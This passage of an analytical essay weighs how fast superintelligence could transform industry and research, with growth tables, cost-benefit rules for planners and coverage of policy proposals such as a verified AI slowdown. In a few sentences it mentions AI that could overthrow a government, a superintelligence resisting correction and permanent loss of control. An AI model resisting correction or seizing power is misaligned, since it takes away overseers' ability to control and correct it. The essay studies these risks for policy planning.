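AI could also learn much faster on the job. If a thousand copies of an AI each spent a day in a different insurance office and shared what they learned, they would gather about four working years of experience. But they would still have to wait for a claim to be settled to see how it turned out, and wait a year between annual audits. And if Narayanan and Kapoor are right that such a capable system needs long practice in the world, AI has to spread through many industries before it can become superintelligent.

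AI could avoid the hardest reorganisations by running new firms instead of changing old ones. A new firm has no old software to replace and no staff who fear for their jobs. It might also need few human staff, a possibility Patel raised with Imas and Phil Trammell, head of economics at Epoch AI.

Suppose a product takes ten steps to make and works only if all ten are done right. If AI gets each step right 99.9 per cent of the time, 99 per cent of the products work. If a person who is right 97 per cent of the time does one of the steps instead, the share falls to 96 per cent. If a working product is worth $10,000, using the person costs the firm about $290 per product, even if the person works for free. Economists call this an O-ring problem, after the faulty seal that destroyed the space shuttle *Challenger*. Today it is a reason to keep unreliable AI out of important work, but Trammell agrees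 that it could later become a reason to keep people away from tasks that AI does better. People might also be far too slow for a firm whose AI systems think thousands of times faster.

The speed at which existing offices adopt AI may therefore be a poor guide to how fast AI-run firms could grow. Those firms would still have to win customers, which they could do with low prices for most products, but some buyers want a person involved. In an experiment by Imas and colleagues, people offered much more for a one-off art print made by a person than for one made by AI. They offered much less for the human-made print when there were 500 copies, but the number of copies made no difference to what they offered for the AI print. If that is typical, the preference for human work is strongest when the work feels personal, so it would be stronger for therapy than for a box of screws.

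Laws are harder to get around. Imas notes that clients pay lawyers partly for a licence and for someone to take responsibility, which a better AI wouldn't change. Astral Codex Ten considers regulation a very strong reason to expect a longer delay, and much of the reason the delay might exceed three years. Trammell thinks such rules are temporary, because more efficient AI-run political systems would probably outcompete the others. That may be right in the long run, but a rule that lasts ten years is enough to keep an industry unchanged until well after superintelligence arrives.

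Laws and customers' preferences also restrain only an AI that respects them. Christiano worries about systems that could overthrow a government. Such a system would ignore licensing rules, though it would still need power stations and machines.

### How fast could machines build more machines?

Cotra suggests judging takeoff by progress in physical technology, such as batteries, materials and robots. Suppose that in 2028 AI can do all the intellectual work of the scientists and engineers in these fields. The speed of takeoff would then be measured by how many years of progress, at the old pace, the fields make in each calendar year.

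Experiments would limit how quickly a superintelligence could change industries. If a medical trial has to follow patients for five years, a superintelligence could run a hundred trials at once and learn far more, but the first full result would still take five years. It could save time by finding early signs that predict the outcome, or by needing fewer trials. Materials and machines are usually quicker to test than medicines, so progress in robotics could speed up much sooner than progress against ageing.

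New designs also have to be turned into real factories. For this reason, *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) discusses a "technology explosion" and an "industrial explosion" separately. Robots are still limited, and Erdil expects that in 2027 AI will control them well enough to fold laundry at roughly human speed, which is a long way from building a chip factory. In the meantime, AI could direct human workers, but the number of workers would limit how much they could build.

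Suppose, though, that robots could do all the work of making more robots, including mining, making parts and building power stations. As in the previous section's fully automated economy, growth would then depend on how much of its output the system reinvested and how long it took to make new machines worth as much as itself. The table assumes that 10 per cent of the machines wear out each year. The last column adds a one-year delay between paying for a new factory and getting output from it.

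| Years for the system to produce its own value | Years to double, 50% reinvested | Years to double, 80% reinvested | 80% reinvested, with a one-year building delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 (like the whole economy today) | 16 | 5.4 | 6.6 |
| 2 | 4.6 | 2.3 | 3.1 |
| 1 | 1.7 | 1.0 | 1.6 |
| 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 1.0 |

Robots that work day and night could produce output equal to their own value faster than today's machinery does, but no such system has been built, so we don't know which row is realistic. Construction delays matter most in the fastest case, where a one-year delay doubles the doubling time. A superintelligence could shorten construction, but it would still have to wait for concrete to set and heavy equipment to arrive.

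The starting point matters as much as the doubling time. If the robot economy begins at 1 per cent of world output and doubles every year, it adds about 1 percentage point to world growth in the first year, 2 in the second and 4 in the third. It takes nearly seven years to grow as large as the rest of the economy. GDP could therefore look fairly normal for a year or two after superintelligence arrived.

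Existing factories might provide a head start. The world makes roughly 90 million vehicles a year. Assuming an average weight of 1.5 tonnes, shifting a tenth of that output by weight to 70-kilogram robots would produce about 190 million robots a year. Weight is a crude measure, because robots need precise motors and sensors that car plants don't make. Still, a government or company willing to convert factories might be able to skip several doublings.

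Energy supply would slow this growth but wouldn't stop it early on. A billion robots that each used 500 watts around the clock would need about 4,400 terawatt-hours of electricity a year, slightly more than the United States uses now. Building the capacity to supply that much would take years, and the data centres running the robots' AI would need power too.

Given these limits, a superintelligence that people allowed to act could probably transform software, media and much office work within a year or two. Construction, manufacturing and energy would take several years even under favourable assumptions, and medicine perhaps longer. Those delays are long enough for superintelligence to arrive before most industries have changed, but much shorter than the decades electricity took to transform industry.

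### What can calm economic data tell us?

Ordinary economic growth is evidence against an early superintelligence only to the extent that a forecaster expects AI to transform industry before research. Suppose a forecaster gives a 40 per cent chance of superintelligence within three years, split evenly between industry being transformed first and research being transformed first. If industry were first on that schedule, growth should already be exceptional, so suppose there would be only a 5 per cent chance of growth as ordinary as today's. In every other case, ordinary growth is expected. Seeing it should lower the forecaster's estimate from 40 per cent to about 26 per cent, nearly all of it from the case where research is first. Ordinary growth alone can't lower the estimate below 25 per cent, however calm the economy stays.

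A forecaster who thought AI had to transform research before industry would learn nothing from GDP about when superintelligence will arrive, while one who was sure industry had to change first could use GDP to almost rule it out within three years. People who draw opposite conclusions from the same productivity figures may therefore agree about the economy and disagree only about whether research or industry changes first.

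Other observations can help to tell the two orders apart.

| What to watch | Favours industry first | Favours research first |
|---|---|---|
| AI research inside the companies | AI's share stalls, and people still choose the experiments | AI's share passes half and keeps rising |
| Work in ordinary firms | AI's share rises several-fold within a few years | AI's share stays at a few per cent while models improve quickly |
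| How models gain new skills | Mostly from long use by customers | Mostly from training inside data centres |
| Limits on progress | Progress slows whenever the supply of computing power does | Progress keeps accelerating with the same computing power |
| Use of computing power | Companies use most of it to serve customers | Companies shift it from customers to their own research |
| Best models | Companies sell them soon after building them | Companies keep them for internal use for longer |
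| World growth | Rises well above 5 per cent before AI matches top experts | Stays near 3 per cent as AI overtakes them |

The first row is the closest to a threshold. Sarma and colleagues suggest that forecasters who expect a long wait should revise their assumptions if AI substantially automates more than half of AI research. Anthropic's estimate of 26 per cent is about halfway to that level.

OpenAI's revenue was flat for two months in the autumn, just as METR reported that Anthropic's progress had doubled in speed. This gap could arise because research is pulling ahead of industry or because benchmarks overstate how useful the models are. The best test would be to give models that excel at AI research unfamiliar jobs in ordinary firms. If they learned the jobs within days, without special training, industries could still look unchanged when superintelligence arrived. If they kept needing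 months of practice in each new occupation, superintelligence would probably not arrive until AI had spread through industry.

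## How should plans weigh a possible transformation against present effects?

It makes sense to prepare now if doing so takes little money or effort compared with the loss it could prevent, and to wait if the planner will soon know more and could still act in time. People with very different forecasts of superintelligence will therefore often make the same choice. When they don't, a smaller commitment that they can cancel or expand later may suit both.

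### A simple rule and its limits

Suppose a planner can pay a cost *c* now to avoid a loss *L* if AI transforms the economy, and the chance of that is *p*. Paying is worthwhile on average if:

*p* × *L* > *c*, or *p* > *c* ÷ *L*

The ratio *c* ÷ *L* is the break-even probability. Suppose a government could spend $10 billion on preparations, and one forecaster puts the chance at 20 per cent while another puts it at 50 per cent.

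| Loss the preparations would avoid | *c* ÷ *L* | Forecaster at 20% | Forecaster at 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 billion | 0.10 | Spend | Spend |
| $30 billion | 0.33 | Don't spend | Spend |
| $15 billion | 0.67 | Don't spend | Don't spend |

The two disagree about spending only when *c* ÷ *L* lies between 0.2 and 0.5. Outside that range, their disagreement about dates doesn't change the decision.

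So far the choice has been now or never, but planners can often wait. Suppose a year's wait would show for certain whether the transformation was coming, but by then a share *d* of the loss would be unavoidable. Acting now costs *c*. Waiting costs nothing if the transformation isn't coming, and *c* + *dL* if it is. Acting now is better than waiting if *c* is less than *p* × (*c* + *dL*), which means:

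*c* ÷ *L* < *d* × *p* ÷ (1 − *p*)

The first condition still has to hold too. The table gives the highest *c* ÷ *L* at which each forecaster should act now.

| Share of the loss that waiting makes unavoidable | Forecaster at 20% | Forecaster at 50% |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| 10% | 0.03 | 0.10 |
| 25% | 0.06 | 0.25 |
| 50% | 0.13 | 0.50 |
| 80% or more | 0.20 | 0.50 |

If waiting does no harm, even the forecaster at 50 per cent should keep the money for now. But planners seldom learn that much in a year. For example, they would learn almost nothing from GDP figures if AI research is going to change before industry does. The less they expect to learn, the closer they should stay to the simple rule.

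Losses far in the future also count for less today. At a discount rate of 5 per cent a year, avoiding a $100 billion loss is worth $91 billion if the loss is two years away and $38 billion if it is 20 years away. Future losses are usually discounted partly because people are expected to be richer later, but an AI boom may not make everyone richer. If the economy grows by 10 per cent a year, the interest-rate formula from the section on investment could justify a discount rate of 11 per cent, so $100 in ten years would count as $35 now. For an office worker who lost their job and whose income never grew, the rate would be 1 per cent and the same $100 would count as $91. A government that used the higher rate to plan income support would badly undervalue it.

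Some losses, such as extinction or a permanent loss of control over AI, are beyond any later compensation. Waiting for proof of such dangers is a poor strategy because it may come too late. But if the possible loss *L* is large enough, almost any precaution passes the test. A one-in-a-million chance of losing $1,000 trillion would justify spending $1 billion. A fair comparison also has to count any small chance that the precaution itself leads to disaster. For instance, a world body with the power to shut down any AI project could abuse that power.

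The rule's biggest weakness is that nobody can measure *p*. In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor object to basing policy on such probabilities at all, because forecasters have neither a record of similar events nor an established theory to derive them from. That is a good reason to distrust a figure like 37 per cent. But planners still have to choose, and rejecting a measure that breaks even at 5 per cent makes sense only if they think the chance is lower. Judging whether the chance is clearly above 5 per cent is much easier than estimating it precisely.

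Planners can also start without probabilities by testing a policy against several futures. The Centre for Future Generations' *The future of AI* offers five for this purpose, from a new "AI winter" to an intelligence explosion. This is a quick way to find policies that work in only one future. It helps less with a policy that does well in four futures and fails disastrously in the fifth, because the planner has to decide how likely the fifth is.

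### A firm, a worker and a government

An insurer is thinking of buying $10 million of machines that sort and scan paper claims. They would last ten years and save $1.8 million a year, but AI might make them worthless after three. The insurer could instead lease them for $1.7 million a year and stop whenever it liked. If it discounts future money at 7 per cent a year, the gains and losses in today's money are:

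| | Machines useful for ten years | Worthless after three | Average if the chance of that is 20% | Average if it is 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buy | +$2.6 million | −$5.3 million | +$1.1 million | −$1.3 million |
| Lease | +$0.7 million | +$0.3 million | +$0.6 million | +$0.5 million |

Here the forecasts matter, because the insurer should buy the scanners if it puts the chance that they become obsolete at 20 per cent and lease them if it puts it at 50. The better choice changes at about 26 per cent. This chance is different from the chance of superintelligence. Ordinary software could make the scanners obsolete by 2029 even without superintelligence, and some equipment, such as a delivery van, might be as useful as ever after superintelligence arrives.

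A worker choosing training may find that the forecasts matter less. Suppose a two-year accounting qualification costs $60,000, including lost wages, and then raises pay by $12,000 a year. A six-month course costs $6,000 and raises pay by $3,000. Over 20 years, ignoring interest:

| | Extra pay lasts | AI ends the extra pay after five years | Average if the chance of that is 20% | Average if it is 50% |
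|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-year qualification | +$156,000 | −$24,000 | +$120,000 | +$66,000 |
| Six-month course | +$52,500 | +$7,500 | +$43,500 | +$30,000 |

The longer qualification is better on average unless the chance is above 77 per cent, because the worker could gain much more from it than they could lose. Someone who couldn't afford to lose $24,000 might still sensibly choose the short course. But $3,000 a year may be generous, since Brookings notes that evidence on the value of short credentials in the job market is limited.

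The worker should worry more about whether anyone will hire a beginner than about a possible transformation. According to the Stanford Digital Economy Lab, a revised version of the ADP payroll study in August 2026 found no widespread displacement, but the employment gap it attributes to AI had widened to 19 per cent for young workers. An applicant would learn more by asking how many of last year's trainees found jobs than by reading any forecast of superintelligence.

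Income support is the easiest of the three cases if the government separates preparing to pay from paying. Suppose it costs $2 billion to set up a system that could quickly pay people who lose their jobs. Without it, 5 million people would each wait an extra six months for $1,500 a month, so $45 billion of support would arrive late. Even if the harm from the delay is only half that sum, the break-even probability is 9 per cent, and both forecasters should want the system. By contrast, paying every American adult $12,000 a year from now on would cost about $3.2 trillion a year, a tenth of GDP, before any AI boom had produced the income to pay for it.

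*A Plan for Economic Security in an AI Future* (Mills, 2025) proposes an index of job disruption that would trigger a tax on corporate equity. Lawmakers could agree on the plan now without knowing whether they would need it. The trigger is hard to choose, because official job figures can be badly wrong at first. Brookings reports that American statisticians cut their March 2025 job count by 898,000, more than the entire fall in white-collar employment since April 2023. Mills also expects company values to soar as jobs disappear. If an AI investment bust caused the job losses, shares would fall too, and the tax would raise less money just when the government needed it most. Paying support whenever unemployment rises, whatever the cause, would at least avoid having to prove that AI was responsible.

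### Resilience, a slowdown or a plan for both dates

In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to prepare for AI to spread as ordinary technologies do, and to build resilience, meaning the ability to absorb unexpected shocks. They favour better defences against misuse, more technical expertise in government, research into how people use AI, and help for organisations that adopt it. They oppose restricting powerful models to a few trusted companies, because this would concentrate power and leave society dependent on those companies' security.

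Most of these measures, such as helping small firms adopt AI, are useful at any level of AI progress. Many small firms say that AI doesn't apply to their business. In Singapore, which runs programmes to make adoption easier, the share of small and medium-sized firms using AI rose from 4.2 per cent in 2023 to 14.5 per cent in 2024, according to Brookings, though much of the rise came from generative AI becoming easy to use. But resilience depends on surviving early failures and learning from them, which might not be possible if a superintelligence resisted correction.

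*AI 2040*, published in July 2026 by the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, sets out "Plan A", a scenario in which the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The scenario is a recommendation, not a prediction. According to Axios' *First look*, the two countries would agree to a slowdown that each could verify, and several companies in several countries would scale up gradually. Daniel Kokotajlo says the companies should be open about "everything but the model weights", the numbers that make up a trained model, so outsiders can check their work.

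Plan A would greatly change the economy. World output in the scenario grows about 200-fold during the 2030s, doubling roughly every 16 months. Average wealth rises about as much, partly because a "Citizen's Dividend" shares out the gains. Governments that followed the plan would therefore still need a way to support people's incomes.

The case for Plan A depends on how much a slowdown would reduce the danger and on whether governments would carry it out. If a slowdown would cut the chance of catastrophe by 10 percentage points but had only a one in five chance of working, pursuing it would cut that chance by 2 points on average. That could still justify a large effort, given what is at stake, but a failed agreement might leave careful developers behind careless ones. In a comment on the announcement, one reader objected that the scenario has political leaders accept the AI safety community's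 view of the world by 2028 and never considers that the US government might take over the companies. Kokotajlo told Axios that it is still good to recommend the right policy to an audience that probably won't listen.

If the short forecasts are wrong and no one could build superintelligence before 2040, the plan to delay it until then would sacrifice little. The inspections and limits on computing would still be a burden, though, and might hold back useful AI that posed no such danger.

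Mowshowitz thinks a plan is bad if it needs more time than a 2027 arrival would allow, or if it assumes that everything happens in 2027 and has no fallback. When progress is exponential, small differences in acceleration can move the arrival by years, so planners can't safely rely on a single date. This advice is sound but hard to follow. Mowshowitz has seen no plan that would make superintelligence likely to go well if someone builds it in 2027, and concludes that people need more time. Preparing for both 2027 and a later date also means that some preparations will turn out to be useless.

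RAND has proposed a similar strategy for the United States, called "Freedom of Action", which Clark (2026), in *Import AI 473*, describes as spending money now to keep options open. It includes technology for verifying international agreements, better information about AI for decision-makers, and emergency plans for a crisis. But keeping every option open is expensive, and the argument for flexibility doesn't settle which to buy first. The rule above suggests starting with those that are cheap now and would take years to build in a crisis, such as verification technology.

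Smith (2026), in *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, doubts that debate should center on such an explosion. In San Francisco, Smith hears people discuss AI safety almost entirely as a question of whether AI will soon improve itself and whether to slow it down to prevent that. Smith's blog had earlier published an argument by the writer Ramez Naam that AI could automate only short pieces of research, that returns were diminishing, and that progress showed no sign of accelerating. METR's November report has since weakened the last point. Luis Garicano and Alex Imas accept that progress has accelerated, but find that each step costs more than the one before.

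Smith's doubt is justified for many plans. A hospital needs protection from AI-assisted hackers whether the hackers' model came from an intelligence explosion or from ten years of steady work. A clerk who loses a job to AI needs the same help in either case. But an explosion would shorten the time between the first clear warning and the worst harm, which would make waiting more dangerous. Whether an explosion will happen therefore matters most when planning for harms that people couldn't undo, and much less for training schemes or business investment.

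In *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, Williams (2026) separates the direction of AI progress from its speed and scale. A government can accept that AI will do more and more research and office work without believing that it will do nearly all of it by 2028. It can go ahead with any measure that depends only on the direction while people argue about the speed.

### Does talk of superintelligence distract from present harms?

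In 2023, an editorial in *Nature* urged people to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today", a view that *Big bang, low bar* quotes and disputes. The worry is that attention is limited, so focusing on extinction leaves less of it for biased software or lost jobs.

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online survey experiments with 10,800 participants. Participants saw news headlines about AI as a catastrophic risk, about its immediate effects on society, or about its benefits. They were much more worried about immediate harms than about catastrophe to begin with. Headlines about catastrophe made them more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about immediate harms. Hoes and Gilardi registered their plans in advance, which limited their freedom to choose an analysis after seeing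 the results.

This is good evidence that reading about one danger doesn't make people worry less about another. It is much weaker evidence about governments and newspapers. A survey respondent can worry about two things at once, but a committee with time for only ten hearings has to leave other topics out. The experiments also measured reactions to a few headlines, not to years of coverage, and predate this year's advances. A proper test of the charge would track whether money and legislative time for present harms fell as interest in superintelligence rose.

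*Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes* argues that concern about one AI risk usually strengthens concern about others. That seems right when the same measure addresses more than one risk. For example, a public body that can test AI models can check them for both bias and dangerous abilities. The claim is less plausible for research grants, where two proposals may compete for the same money.

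Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) found that messages about extinction had not produced lasting public engagement, and that concern about AI rose when messages dealt with closer harms, such as lost jobs, damaged relationships and poor mental health. If so, campaigners who care most about extinction might gain more support for action on superintelligence by talking about employment, but they would still need to explain why help for displaced workers isn't enough.

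### The economists' letter and the Federal Reserve

Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *We Must Act Now* (2026) announced a four-sentence open letter, released on 13 July 2026 by more than 200 economists and AI researchers, including 16 Nobel laureates. The letter warns that AI "may become radically more powerful over the next 10 years" and could transform the economy more than the Industrial Revolution did, in far less time. ABC News' *Economists say 'we must act now' on AI's economic impact* (2026) reports that the letter calls on leaders to build the incentives, guardrails and institutions needed to make AI complement people.

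The signatories have different forecasts. They include Daron Acemoglu, whose estimate of AI's effect on productivity is among the lowest, and Anton Korinek, who helped design the scenario with 15 per cent growth. A month earlier, according to beSpacific's *We Must Act Now* (2026), *The Wall Street Journal* had asked 16 leading economists what AI would do to jobs. Eight expected no net change, five expected losses and three gains. Economists who disagree this much can still agree to prepare if preparation takes few enough resources.

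The signatories could also agree because the letter asks for so little. It names no tax, benefit or regulation. Mordecai Kurz, a Stanford economist who signed it, told *AI Tech Brief* that it was too weak because it established no principle for the government to follow. Korinek's argument that "waiting for certainty means arriving too late" is correct for measures that take years to build, but it doesn't show which measures those are. Some signatories also work for AI companies, and Korinek was on leave at Anthropic.

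On 16 November, Federal Reserve chairman Kevin Warsh described three scenarios that Fed staff are studying. EconoTimes' *Fed chair says super intelligence could reshape growth and jobs* (2026) summarises them.

| Scenario | Growth | Unemployment | What else happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared gains | Stays above its long-run average | Stays low | Workers and owners of capital both benefit |
| Job displacement | Stays above its long-run average | Rises above the level of full employment | AI replaces some workers faster than they find new jobs |
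| Disappointment | Slows, then recovers without the hoped-for productivity gains | Rises more sharply | Expected returns and share prices fall |

Warsh called these illustrations, not forecasts, and thought the most accurate scenario was probably one nobody had described yet. He used the term "super intelligence" throughout. *Fed Chairman Warsh grapples with AI's potential economic impact* (Rugaber, 2026) explains that an executive order from President Trump requires federal agencies to use that name for AI in general, so the term doesn't mean that the Federal Reserve expects AI far beyond human ability. None of the three scenarios includes explosive growth, so they are a better guide to the next few years than to a world with superintelligence.

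They also leave out rising prices, an effect that is already visible. Rugaber reports that several of Warsh's colleagues blame data-centre construction for higher prices for chips, electronics, electricity and copper, and that smartphone prices rose in October at the fastest pace on record. Warsh didn't mention inflation. A central bank that cut interest rates in the hope of future productivity gains could make these price rises worse.

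The Federal Reserve can wait before changing interest rates because of AI, since it can raise or lower them at its next meeting. It has less reason to wait on security, because nobody can strengthen a payment system in the middle of an attack. *Kevin Warsh has Fed staff building Wall Street-style contingencies for AI outcomes* (Pringle, 2026) quotes Warsh's concern about attacks on critical infrastructure. *Firms, not tech, set pace of AI adoption, economists tell Warsh* (Central Banking, 2026) reports that economists at the same conference described AI use as "wide but shallow" and said that firms, not technology, set the pace of adoption. They also warned of a "China shock" for white-collar workers, referring to the surge of Chinese imports that eliminated jobs in many American factory towns. National unemployment could stay low while particular cities or occupations suffered badly.

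### What makes sense for both early and late dates

Some measures would be worth their cost whether superintelligence arrived before 2030 or after 2040.

| Measure | If superintelligence comes before 2030 | If it comes after 2040 |
|---|---|---|
| Survey how many working hours AI handles | Shows whether industry is changing or only research | Improves ordinary economic policy |
| Have AI companies report how much of their research AI does | Gives governments some warning | Corrects exaggerated forecasts |
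| Prepare income support that can start quickly | Helps people through sudden job losses | Helps in ordinary recessions |
| Strengthen power grids, hospitals and payment systems | Limits the damage from much more capable attackers | Limits the damage from today's attackers |
| Develop ways to verify an agreement to slow AI | Makes a slowdown possible at short notice | Leaves time to improve the methods |
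| Lease equipment that AI could make obsolete | Limits losses | Costs somewhat more than buying |

The first five cost little compared with the harm they could prevent. People on opposite sides of the debate about timing already support some of them. In their joint essay, Narayanan, Kapoor and the *AI 2027* team agreed that AI companies should be more transparent, that outsiders should audit them, and that governments need more capacity to follow what the companies are doing.

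Personal savings belong on the list too. Someone who stops saving because they expect superintelligence to make everyone rich soon is assuming that it will arrive early, that it will be safe, and that the government will share the gains. If any of these assumptions is wrong, the savings will be useful, and they could matter even more to someone who loses their job in 2029.

Other plans work only if the transformation comes at a particular time. A 15-year retraining programme with no early review would come too late if change were rapid. Borrowing heavily against the tax revenue from an AI boom could cause a debt crisis if the boom took until the 2040s. A company that signs a ten-year contract for today's AI software loses with or without superintelligence, because much better and cheaper software will probably be on sale within a year or two. A government that waits for GDP to surge before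 it prepares will have time only if AI transforms industry before it transforms research.
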